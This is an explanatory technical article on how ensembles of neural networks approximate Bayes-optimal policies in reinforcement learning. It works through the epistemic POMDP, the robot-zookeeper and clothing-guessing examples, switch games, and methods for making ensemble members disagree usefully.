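# Ensemble approximations to Bayes-optimal policies in reinforcement learning

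## Why limited training makes the test environment partly hidden

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers usually train the agent in a limited set of environments and then use it in similar ones, such as new levels of a game or new buildings for a robot. The agent therefore cannot know exactly how a new environment will behave. A Bayes-optimal policy is the way of acting that earns the most reward on average over everything the environment might be, given what the agent saw in training. Computing this policy exactly is infeasible for almost any problem of practical size. Ensemble methods approximate it by training several neural networks, treating each one as a guess about the unknown environment, and combining them into a single policy.

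### Decision processes and contexts

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, where a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one (at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps off keeps about 35% of its worth). The expected return of $\pi$ in an environment $M$ is

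$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity counted from state $s$ onward. The best achievable value, $V^*$, obeys a recursion that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give among the basics of the field, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

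In a fully known MDP, a memoryless policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, can do as well as any policy with a memory, even without randomising. This is because the current state already contains everything that bears on the future. The guarantee no longer holds when limited training leaves the MDP partly unknown.

Researchers use contextual MDPs to distinguish training from testing. The state splits into a context $c$, such as a maze layout, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and a part that changes from step to step. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a common set-up: training and test contexts come from the same distribution, and the agent must perform in the test contexts without fine-tuning or an adaptation period. Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, works this way, usually with 200 levels for training and the full range of levels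 for testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the drop in performance by the generalisation gap, which is the return in training contexts minus the return in new ones.

### The robot zookeeper

An agent that is optimal in 200 levels can be far from optimal in the next one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to feed the otters. In each zoo, the robot gets a picture of a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the otter enclosure. It can read the map and go straight there, or it can look through the windows of all the habitats, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo.

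During training, the robot sees the same few maps repeatedly and learns to classify all of them, so reading the map beats the 95% success rate of peeking. Any algorithm that searches for the best policy in the training zoos will settle on map-reading. But each new zoo has a new map, and the robot misreads some of these. If it fails in more than one new zoo out of twenty, peeking is the better plan, even though it was the worse plan in every training zoo.

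Suppose the reader gets every training map right and 80% of new ones, and finding the otters earns a reward of 1. Map-reading then returns 1.00 in training and 0.80 at test, a generalisation gap of 0.20. Peeking returns 0.95 in both, so it has no gap.

Nothing in this task is hidden in the usual sense. The map shows where the otters are. What the robot lacks is the correct way to read maps, and a few training zoos do not settle it. Bayesian statistics has a standard description for this state of ignorance. A prior $P(M)$ assigns a probability to each environment $M$ that might be the true one before any data come in. After the training data $D$, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior,

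$$P(M \mid D) \propto P(M)\,P(D \mid M),$$

so candidates that predicted the data well gain weight and candidates that contradict the data drop out. For the zookeeper, the survivors agree about every training map and disagree about new ones. Their disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. (The roll of a fair die is the other kind: no amount of data helps.)

A robot can also use the posterior to do better than it would by always following the map or always peeking. Suppose half of the new maps look much like the training maps, so the map reader gets 99% of them right, and it gets only 61% of the other half right. Its average is still 80%. A robot that follows the map in the first half and peeks in the second succeeds 97% of the time. To do this, it has to recognize when it is uncertain, and ordinary training does not reward this because no uncertainty remains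 in the training zoos.

With enough training zoos, one could build a better map reader, and Ghosh and colleagues agree. Once the network reads more than 95% of new maps correctly, plain map-reading beats plain peeking. Their point concerns the long period before that, when the network still makes errors and a safer fallback exists. It also separates reinforcement learning from ordinary image classification. A classifier gets one guess per image and every mistake counts the same, so its best guess is the most likely label, however unsure it is. The robot can take several steps, and some of its options depend on the uncertain fact much more than others do, so its degree of uncertainty changes what it should do.

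### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose full state the agent cannot see. Ghosh and colleagues build one out of the posterior and call it the epistemic POMDP. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment $M$ from $P(M \mid D)$. The agent acts in $M$ until the episode ends, and never learns directly which $M$ it got. Formally:

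- The hidden state is the pair $(M, s_t)$: the identity of the environment and the current state within it.
- The observation is $s_t$ alone.
- The initial distribution is $P(M \mid D)\,\rho_M(s_0)$.
- The transition probability from $(M,s)$ to $(M',s')$ under action $a$ is $\delta(M'=M)\,T_M(s' \mid s,a)$. The factor $\delta$ equals 1 if $M'$ and $M$ are the same and 0 otherwise, so the environment cannot change in mid-episode.
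- The reward is $r_M(s,a)$.

In a contextual problem, each $M$ is a complete hypothesis about all the contexts, not a single level. For instance, it specifies how every possible map relates to its zoo. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) stress in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the agent always acts in some ordinary MDP, and that the partial observability is a way of interpreting the objective.

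The construction is useful because expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals expected return at test. The proof is short. Assume the prior is right, in the sense that the true environment really is a draw from $P(M)$. Imagine very many such draws, each producing its own training data, and keep only the cases that produced exactly the data $D$. Among those cases, the share in which the truth is $M$ is $P(M \mid D)$; that is simply what a posterior means. The average test return of a policy over them is

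$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big] = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,J_M(\pi),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if there is a continuum of candidates. An episode of the epistemic POMDP draws $M$ with exactly these probabilities and then pays the return of $\pi$ in $M$, so its expected return is the same sum. Whatever policy is best in the epistemic POMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal for the test.

The equality holds only on average over environments compatible with the data, and guarantees nothing about the particular one the agent meets. It also depends heavily on the prior, so a method built on it is limited by how accurately it represents uncertainty. If the designer's prior leads to a posterior in which the map reader is reliable in 99% of new zoos when the real figure is 80%, the optimal policy in that epistemic POMDP follows the map and averages 0.80.

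The Bayesian objective averages a policy's return over the environments compatible with the data, but other objectives are possible. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a robust objective, which scores a policy by its return in the worst of those environments. If a zookeeper's candidate environments put the map reader's success anywhere between 90% and 100%, with an average of 97%, the map is better than peeking under the Bayesian objective, 0.97 against 0.95. Peeking is better under the robust objective, because the map scores only 0.90 in the worst candidate. The paper studies offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. The epistemic POMDP applies to that setting unchanged, since a fixed dataset also leaves parts of the environment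 undetermined.

When the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its past observations become informative again. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 paper, an agent drives across a city and has little data on a side street. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two environments, one with light traffic on that street and one with heavy traffic, and that the probability of a queue at the first corner is 0.1 under light traffic and 0.8 under heavy traffic. If the agent meets a queue, the weight on light traffic falls from 0.5 to $0.05/(0.05+0.40)$, about 11%, and turning back to the main road may now be the better choice. These weights, updated during the episode, are the agent's belief. A policy that uses what has happened so far in the episode is called adaptive, and Ghosh and colleagues prove in the same paper that the Bayes-optimal policy is, in general, adaptive.

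### Older roots in Bayes-adaptive decision processes

Treating unknown parameters as a hidden part of the state long predates deep learning. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, trace the earliest formulation to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, and control engineers studied the same problem in the 1960s under the name dual control. The modern reference is Duff's (2002) dissertation, *Optimal learning*, on what the field now calls the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

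A Bayes-adaptive MDP gets rid of the hidden variable by making the belief part of the state. The agent does not know the environment, but it does know its own belief $b$, so the pair $(s,b)$, the hyperstate, is fully visible. After action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the belief moves by Bayes' rule,

$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\,T_M(s' \mid s,a),$$

and, if the rewards are known, the best value satisfies a Bellman equation over hyperstates:

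$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_M b(M)\,T_M(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b')\Big].$$

An action's value now comes from both its immediate reward and the better-informed belief $b'$ it leads to. The equation includes the trade-off between them without a separate bonus for exploration. An agent that follows it will usually still earn less reward than one that knew the environment from the start, because learning about the environment takes steps.

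Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflect-then-Plan* that the epistemic POMDP is an instance of this model. The mathematics is the same, but performance is measured over a different period. Duff defined optimal learning by the total reward over an agent's entire interaction with its world, including the learning period. Much later work also counts performance during learning. In *EUBRL*, for example, Ma and Lee (2025) judge their algorithm partly by regret, the shortfall from the optimal value summed over $T$ steps of learning, and their near-optimality guarantee for regret holds when $T$ is large. In the generalisation problem, the score is the return of a single test episode after training has ended.

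This changes which methods look good. Thompson sampling, a classic method for long learning runs, draws one environment from the posterior, acts as if it were the true one, and draws again later. Over thousands of episodes, the information gained from its mistakes makes up for them. A zookeeper using Thompson sampling for one episode would draw one reading of the map and go to the enclosure it marks. This succeeds no more often than following the most likely reading and, with the numbers above, less often than peeking. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) conclude that a single test episode favours policies that exploit what they already know over policies that explore thoroughly. Exploration can still be worthwhile, but its benefits have to come before the episode ends.

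### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The Bellman equation over hyperstates defines the Bayes-optimal policy, but there are usually too many hyperstates to solve it exactly. In Duff's formulation, the belief is a table of counts of how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and every step raises one count by one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that if any state can follow any other, $|S|^t$ hyperstates are reachable at a horizon of $t$ steps. With ten states and twenty steps, that is $10^{20}$. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, had earlier called the general problem intractable. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, note that the belief-space problem may even be infinite, and use sampled look-ahead to find a near-optimal answer. The best-known exception is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with only one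 state, which can be solved exactly and efficiently.

Restricting the agent to a short list of candidate environments reduces computation less than one would hope. For a list of $|\Theta|$ candidates that includes the true environment, and beliefs rounded to a finite grid, Arumugam and Singh give the time complexity of standard value iteration as on the order of $|X|\,|A|\,|S|\,|\Theta|\,H$, where $|X|$ is the number of hyperstates and $H$ is the length of the episode. With ten candidates and belief weights in steps of 0.1, the grid has 92,378 points. A toy problem with 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 steps then needs about 370 trillion elementary operations, and twenty candidates increase the grid alone to 20 million points. Some problems are easier than these totals suggest, because the Bayes-optimal policy coincides with the ordinary optimal one once the agent has identified the true environment.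 If the agent can do this in the first few steps, the problem needs little planning under uncertainty.

All of this assumes that the agent is given a posterior. For a game whose states are 64-by-64-pixel images, the posterior would be a probability distribution over every way the unseen levels might look and behave, and nobody can write that down. Ghosh and colleagues judge in the 2022 paper that no one can obtain an accurate posterior in most applications of interest.

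An ensemble deals with both obstacles by replacing the posterior $P(M \mid D)$ with a small set of samples. The designer looks for a policy that does well on average over $n$ candidates $M_1,\dots,M_n$, each with weight $1/n$. Each ensemble member is a network, trained separately or jointly with the others, that stands for one candidate. It may represent the environment itself, a policy for it or a value function, and how to merge the members depends on which. The experiments of Ghosh and colleagues on Procgen used four members, and the main experiments of Ni and colleagues used a hundred learned models. Four equally weighted members can represent probabilities only in steps of 25%, too coarse for the zookeeper's decision, which depends on a 5% risk. If the true posterior puts 80% on one reading of a new map, four independent samples will all have that reading about 41% of the time, and the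 robot will then see no reason to peek. A possibility that no member represents has weight zero, and it stays at zero throughout the episode because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights.

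## What the best policy does in small solved cases

In a few very small problems, one can work out the Bayes-optimal policy by hand and compare it with what ordinary training produces. Ghosh et al. (2021) do this for a game in which the agent guesses what an image shows, and for two even simpler games with switches.

### The guessing game

Each episode starts with an image of a piece of clothing, and the agent has to guess its label. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again for the same image. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of wrong guesses.

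As with the zookeeper's map, the image determines the correct label, but an agent trained on only some images cannot reliably label new ones. In the epistemic POMDP, each candidate environment is a labelling function that assigns a label to every possible image and agrees with all the training labels. Suppose the posterior consists of 25 equally likely labelling functions, and 16 of them label a new image as a t-shirt, 4 as a coat, 4 as a pullover and 1 as a shirt. The label probabilities $p_y$ are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

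An agent with a memory has no reason to repeat a guess, because a label that failed once will fail again. Its policy comes down to an order in which to try the labels. If label $y$ is in position $T_y$ and turns out to be the true one, the agent makes $T_y - 1$ wrong guesses, so the expected number is

$$\sum_y p_y\,(T_y - 1).$$

If a less likely label $a$ comes just before a more likely label $b$, swapping them lowers the average number of wrong guesses by $p_b$, because $b$ moves up one place, and raises it by $p_a$, because $a$ moves down one. Since $p_b > p_a$, the average falls, so the best order contains no such pair and runs from the most likely label to the least likely. For the clothing image, this process of elimination makes $0.16 \times 1 + 0.16 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 3 = 0.60$ wrong guesses on average. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, a 2024 paper in information theory, gives the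 same rule for an adversary who guesses a secret by asking "Is it $x$?" until the answer is yes.

Elimination is also the simplest form of Bayesian updating. When "t-shirt" fails, the labelling functions that assign that label are eliminated, and the probabilities of the other three labels rise to 44%, 44% and 11%.

### The best policy without a memory

After a wrong guess, a memoryless policy faces exactly the same image as before, so it must use the same probabilities $\pi_y$ at every step. If $y$ is the true label, the policy needs $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average to hit it. The expected number of guesses is therefore $\sum_y p_y/\pi_y$, and the number of wrong ones is one less. To minimise this while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, one adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative for each label to zero:

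$$-\frac{p_y}{\pi_y^2} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_y = \frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_z \sqrt{p_z}}.$$

The best memoryless policy guesses each label $y$ with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability $p_y$. On average, it makes $\left(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\right)^2 - 1$ wrong guesses. In the example, the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and sum to 1.8. The policy therefore guesses "t-shirt" 44% of the time, "coat" and "pullover" 22% each and "shirt" 11%, and it averages $1.8^2 - 1 = 2.24$ wrong guesses.

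The table compares this with other ways of playing. In the right-hand column, the episode stops after 20 guesses, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses, no limit | With a 20-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, most likely label first | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Most likely label once, then uniformly random | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Square-root rule at every step | 2.24 | 2.20 |
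| Sampling from the posterior at every step | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| Uniformly random at every step | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Most likely label at every step | infinite | 7.20 |

Repeating the top guess is right on the first try in 64% of episodes, more often than any policy that randomises from the start. In the other 36%, it repeats the same wrong guess until the episode ends, so it does worse overall than every other policy except Thompson sampling that draws one label per episode and keeps it. That version of Thompson sampling averages 10.8 wrong guesses with the limit in place.

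When the number of guesses is unlimited, sampling labels from the posterior takes as many guesses on average as sampling them uniformly. If the true label has probability $p$, the sampler needs $1/p$ guesses on average to reach it. Each label therefore contributes $p \times 1/p = 1$ guess to the overall average, so four labels take four guesses however informative the posterior is. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* reports the same result for random security screening: testing people in proportion to their prior probability of guilt finds the culprit no faster than testing at random, because the screeners keep retesting the same high-probability innocents. Square-root sampling is faster than posterior sampling but slower than going through a list sorted by probability. In the paper's calculations, it often needs only about twice as many tests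 as the sorted list, and the clothing example is similar, with 3.24 guesses against 1.60.

The rule appears in several fields. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) derived it in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* for an agent that retries an unknown task until it succeeds. In their example, a cookie is in one of two jars, and a policy that always opens the left jar may never find it. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020) connected memoryless guessing to Rényi entropy, a family of measures of uncertainty, in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* In the case considered here, the logarithm of the minimum expected number of guesses is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2.

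The discount factor determines how much the best memoryless policy randomises. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first guess counts, as in ordinary image classification, and the best policy always guesses the most likely label. With the probabilities above, this remains the best memoryless policy up to $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the best memoryless policy guesses "t-shirt" 53% of the time, the next two labels 21% each and "shirt" 5%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, these percentages approach those given by the square-root rule.

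### When randomising helps

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that an agent that remembers everything never needs to randomise. Each history of observations and actions comes up at most once in an episode. A random choice at that point earns the average of its options, and at least one option earns no less than that average, so the agent can take that option instead.

This argument fails for a memoryless policy, which cannot assign a different action to each occurrence of the same observation. Randomising at least lets its actions vary. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with three hidden states, two actions and an observation that never changes. The best policy with fixed action probabilities takes the second action about 39% of the time and beats both policies that always take the same action.

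In the guessing game, a policy that depends only on the step number can eliminate labels without recording past guesses, by trying the first label at step one, the second at step two and so on. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) searches for deterministic policies of this type, which choose an action from the current observation and the time, to avoid tracking histories or beliefs. Such policies are generally suboptimal, but they match the optimum in the guessing game because, until the game ends, the agent can learn only that its last guess was wrong.

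Errors in the posterior also harm elimination much less than the square-root rule. Suppose an overconfident network outputs 0.97, 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.005 for the clothing image when the true probabilities are still 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Elimination still makes 0.60 wrong guesses because the order of the labels is unchanged. The square-root rule now makes 4.2 instead of 2.24 because it guesses the less likely labels too rarely. If the network gives the true label a probability of zero, the square-root rule never guesses it, whereas elimination guesses it last.

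### What ordinary training learns

Ghosh and colleagues ran the guessing game on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They trained an agent on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and tested it on images it had not seen. Before training, they gave the algorithm a record of every possible guess for every training image, so that poor exploration could not explain a bad result.

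The DQN agent learned to name one label for each image and repeat it, so on a test image it was either right at once or wrong until the time ran out. Two variants handled wrong guesses differently. One used the DQN agent's first guess and, if that failed, picked labels at random. The other eliminated wrong labels as it went, using the ranking from a separately trained image classifier. All three performed equally well on the training images, but the DQN agent did worst on the test images.

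If the first guess is right for 85% of test images, repeating it averages $0.15 \times 20 = 3$ wrong guesses per image. Switching to random guesses after the first miss averages about 1.3. Elimination averages 0.15 if the second guess is always right, and 0.75 even if the agent tries the other nine labels in random order. The classifier is equally accurate in every case, so the differences come entirely from what the agent does after a mistake.

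The experiment measures how much adapting helps, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to adapt, because the researchers wrote the elimination rule themselves. Ordinary training gives an agent little incentive to learn the rule, since an agent that knows every training label gains nothing from a good second guess. Adding memory to the network does not by itself change this.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the same failure in mazes that the agent views in full from above. If the agent misjudges an unfamiliar maze and walks into a wall, its position and observation stay the same, so a deterministic memoryless policy walks into the wall again. Adding some randomness would free it, but the right amount differs from state to state. They also construct a tree-shaped task in which adding randomness in every state is nearly as bad as acting at random.

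### A policy that is optimal in most environments

If a single policy is optimal in every environment that the posterior allows, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. But a policy that is optimal in nearly all of them can do worse than random play, as a game with one switch shows.

At each step the agent either stays, which pays 0, or flips the switch. With probability 0.9 it is in an environment where every flip pays 1, and with probability 0.1 in one where every flip costs 10. The policy "always flip" is thus optimal with 90% probability. Its expected reward per step is

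$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1,$$

which at $\gamma = 0.9$ adds up to a return of $-1$. An agent that tosses a coin at each step flips half as often and gets $-0.5$. Never flipping gets 0, so the example is no argument for tossing coins. It shows only that the probability of being optimal is a poor guide to expected return, because it leaves out how much the policy loses when it is wrong.

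The same thing happens at any level of confidence if the penalty is large enough. When the bad environment has probability $\varepsilon$, "always flip" loses to the coin whenever the penalty exceeds $1/\varepsilon - 1$. For a 1% chance, the penalty has to be above 99. If the returns in a task all lie within a fixed range, however, a policy that is optimal with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ falls short of the Bayes-optimal return by at most $\varepsilon$ times that range. The danger is greatest in tasks where rare failures carry very large penalties.

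### The two-switch game

In a second game, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is wrong in every environment, even though no environment has a low probability and no penalty is extreme. The game has two equally likely environments, A and B, and two switches. Switch 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and $-2$ in B, switch 2 gives $-2$ in A and 1 in B, and staying gives 0 in both.

An agent that knew it was in A would always flip switch 1, and one that knew it was in B would always flip switch 2. Both would earn a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that doesn't know which one it is in expects $(1-2)/2 = -0.5$ from either switch. A memoryless policy that flips a switch with probability $q$ at each step therefore expects $-0.5q$ per step and a return of $-5q$, whichever switches it chooses. The best memoryless policy sets $q = 0$, so it always stays and earns 0. This policy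 is deterministic, which shows that the best policy with limited memory is not always random.

An agent with a memory can do much better if it sees its rewards. (If it observes only the state, as in the formal definition, and the states look the same in A and B, it learns nothing by flipping a switch, and staying is the best policy even with a memory.) With visible rewards, one flip settles the matter. The agent tries either switch, keeps it if it pays 1 and changes to the other if it pays $-2$. From the second step on, it collects 1 per step, so its return is

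$$-0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.5.$$

Staying for one step before trying a switch would give only $0.9 \times 8.5 = 7.65$, so the agent should flip immediately. The expected return of 8.5 is 1.5 below what an agent that knew its environment would get, but flipping is still worthwhile whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. An agent that considers only its next reward will never flip, since the first flip loses 0.5 on average.

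These results limit what an ensemble can do with separately trained policies. Suppose a designer trains one member to optimality in A and another in B. The first always flips switch 1 and the second always flips switch 2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that flips each switch half the time and earns $-5$. Giving one member more weight or picking one at random for the whole episode also earns $-5$. Staying would earn 0, but both members give it zero probability, so no rule that only redistributes probability among the members' own actions can select it. Adding more members from the same two environments doesn't help. The designer would have to combine more than the members' preferred actions, for example their estimates of the return from staying, or train the members in a way that takes the combined policy into account.

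If rewards are visible, this particular ensemble can reach the full 8.5 by updating its weights during the episode, because either member's switch is a good first move and the first reward shows which member to follow afterwards. Updating the weights would not help the robot zookeeper. The optimal policy in each candidate environment reads the map correctly and never needs to peek through a window, so an ensemble of these policies never peeks, whatever its weights, even on a map where its members disagree completely.

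## Making ensemble members that disagree for the right reasons

The robot zookeeper can notice a doubtful map only if its ensemble members read that map differently. Ideally, they would agree on everything the training zoos settle and split on the rest in proportion to the posterior. Small problems don't need an ensemble for this. Ma and Lee work with finite tables of states and actions and choose priors for which Bayes' rule has a closed-form solution, so they can calculate the disagreement within the belief directly. One of their measures is the mutual information,

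$$H(\bar p) - \sum_M b(M)\,H(p_M),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, $p_M$ is the prediction of candidate $M$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. If half the candidates are certain that the otters are on the left and half are certain that they are on the right, the average prediction is an even split. Its entropy is one bit and each candidate's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is one bit. If every candidate predicts an even split, as for a fair coin, both terms are one bit and the disagreement is zero.

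Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network that takes images as input, so the designer has to make the ensemble members disagree some other way. The usual methods vary the training data, the initial weights, a fixed random function inside each network, or the targets that value networks learn from.

### Shared errors set the ceiling

Suppose four members each choose the right route in 60% of new levels. If their errors are independent, all four fail in $0.4^4$ of the levels, or about 2.6%, so at least one is right in about 97%. If they all fail in the same levels, at least one is right in only 60%, the same as a single network. The share of levels in which at least one member is right is an upper limit on the success rate of any rule that picks one member's route in each level.

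Real ensembles lie in between, and a fairly small overlap in failures lowers the limit a lot. Suppose every member fails in 20% of new levels, and in the rest each member is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each member is still right in 60% of all new levels. At least one of the four is now right in just under 80%, and adding more members of the same kind can never raise this above 80%.

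Shared errors are also harder to detect. If all four members make the same mistakes, they agree on a wrong route in 40% of new levels, compared with at most 2.6% if their errors are independent.

### Resampling the training levels

Ghosh and colleagues approximate a posterior sample by drawing from the training contexts with replacement, a technique statisticians call the bootstrap. With 200 Procgen levels, each member gets 200 draws. The chance that a particular level never comes up is

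$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.367,$$

so a member trains on about $200 \times 0.633 \approx 127$ distinct levels. About 53 of these come up more than once and count for more in its training.

The spread between members represents uncertainty about which levels happened to be in the training set. If a habit depends on a handful of levels, some members won't learn it. But each member also misses about 73 levels that a single agent could have used, when having too few levels is already the problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, each of the four members also got only a quarter of the environment steps that a single agent got.

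Resampling cannot add anything that is missing from all 200 levels. If the otter enclosure is next to the entrance in every training zoo, it is also there in every resample, and all the members may learn to ignore the map. A resample also doesn't specify what happens in new levels, because the candidate environment it defines contains only the levels drawn. A member's behavior in a new level therefore depends on how its network extrapolates.

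The designer can test any two members on the levels that neither trained on, about 27 of the 200, to see whether they fail on the same ones. Only three or four levels will be new to all four members, which is too few to measure a joint failure rate.

Some evidence suggests that resampled members help. Ghosh and colleagues trained an ensemble without their full method's disagreement penalty, and it generalised better than a single agent but worse than the full method. Since its members also started from different weights, the result doesn't isolate the effect of resampling. On the game Maze with 50 training levels, the single agent's test return fell during training to below that of the random starting policy. The full method avoided this, although each member trained on only about 32 distinct levels. Ghosh and colleagues still call their few samples a crude approximation to the epistemic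 POMDP.

### Different initial weights

The simplest way to get different networks is to train each one on all the data from a different random starting point. Training changes only what the data constrain, and the rest keeps traces of the starting weights. In a linear model that fits its data exactly, this can be written down. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the members' predictions at a new input $x_\star$ is

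$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions the training data never varied. The formula comes from Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose the inputs are the shape and colour of a map symbol and the colour value was always 0 in training. A new symbol with a colour value of 1 then produces a variance of $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 0.01, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 1. The location of the disagreement is informative, since it appears where the data say nothing. Its size reflects a setting of the training procedure.

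Disagreement can also vanish while the uncertainty remains. Young considers networks trained on so many related problems that each learns the correct Bayesian prediction. If that prediction is an even split between left and right, every member outputs the same split and the ensemble shows no disagreement. In experiments on this case, the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant.

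His example also shows that removing epistemic uncertainty, usually defined as the kind that more data would remove, can depend on where the data come from. A hidden bit determines the label at one input, but all the training data come from another input, where labels are coin flips. More of the same data would never reveal the bit, but a single observation at the first input would. Similarly, a robot that trains only in zoos with the otters in the northern half may learn nothing about how maps mark the southern half, however many such zoos it visits.

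Using different starting weights also doesn't reveal errors caused by what the networks have in common. If the architecture makes one wrong reading of a map much easier to learn than the right one, every member may learn the wrong one.

### Fixed random prior functions

A prior function is a random network $g_i$ added to ensemble member $i$. The member's prediction is $f_i(x) + g_i(x)$, and training changes only $f_i$. Suppose the correct output at a training input is 3, and two members have prior values of 1 and −2 there. Their trainable parts learn to output 2 and 5, so both members predict 3. Far from the data, training has not made the trainable parts cancel the priors, so the predictions differ.

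How far the cancellation spreads depends on the shape of the prior. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that the usual prior, a small random network, was almost a straight line over the range they tested. A few data points determine a straight line everywhere, so the ensemble became confident even in wide gaps between the data. They replaced these priors with sums of cosine waves of random frequency. The designer sets the typical distance between bends through a length scale $\ell$.

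In the idealised version of this prior, a Gaussian process, one exact observation leaves a fraction $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$ of the original variance at distance $d$. At a distance of 0.5, that is 22% for $\ell = 1$ and 98% for $\ell = 0.25$. The disagreement therefore depends on where the data lie and on the designer's assumption about how quickly the right answer can change between inputs. It is only as reliable as the measure of distance, since two game screens can be almost identical pixel by pixel and still require different actions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested their priors on compact state descriptions, not on images.

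### Separate and shared targets for value networks

Value networks have a further source of agreement, because they learn partly from their own predictions. A network $Q_i(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a').$$

With shared targets, the designer combines all the networks' value estimates for the next state, for example by taking their minimum, and trains every network towards the same number.

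Sharing targets removes the members' disagreement about future value. If each member's fit adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every step of a ten-step path, then with independent targets and $\gamma = 0.9$, the errors accumulate to a spread of $\sigma\sqrt{1+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{18}} \approx 2.15\,\sigma$ at the start of the path. If the members share their average as the target, they all use the same estimate of future value, so the spread at the start is just $\sigma$.

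Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a worse problem in offline methods that use ensembles to penalise actions with uncertain values. Many of these methods compute a shared target from the mean of the ensemble's estimates minus a penalty, their standard deviation. This penalty can raise a value estimate instead of lowering it, because a network's outputs at different inputs depend on each other. Suppose the estimate at a point A depends on the target at a training point B with a weight of −0.8, and the penalty is 1 at A and 2 at the point that follows B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty lowers B's target by 1.8, which raises the estimate at A by 1.44. Subtracting A's own penalty of 1 still leaves the estimate 0.44 higher than it would be without any penalties.

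Independent targets cannot turn the penalty into a bonus, because each network carries its own errors through before the designer calculates the standard deviation, which cannot be negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that shared targets produced at least one bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulations with small linear models.

They also compared the two designs on antmaze, a set of offline tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze. Both shared-target versions failed completely. With 64 independently trained networks, the scores on the two large mazes were 72.6 and 71.4, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they cite. The code for the two designs differed by two lines. Ensembles that saved compute by sharing most of their weights between members failed with most settings. But on simpler walking and running tasks, four members with a shared minimum did as well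 as four with independent targets.

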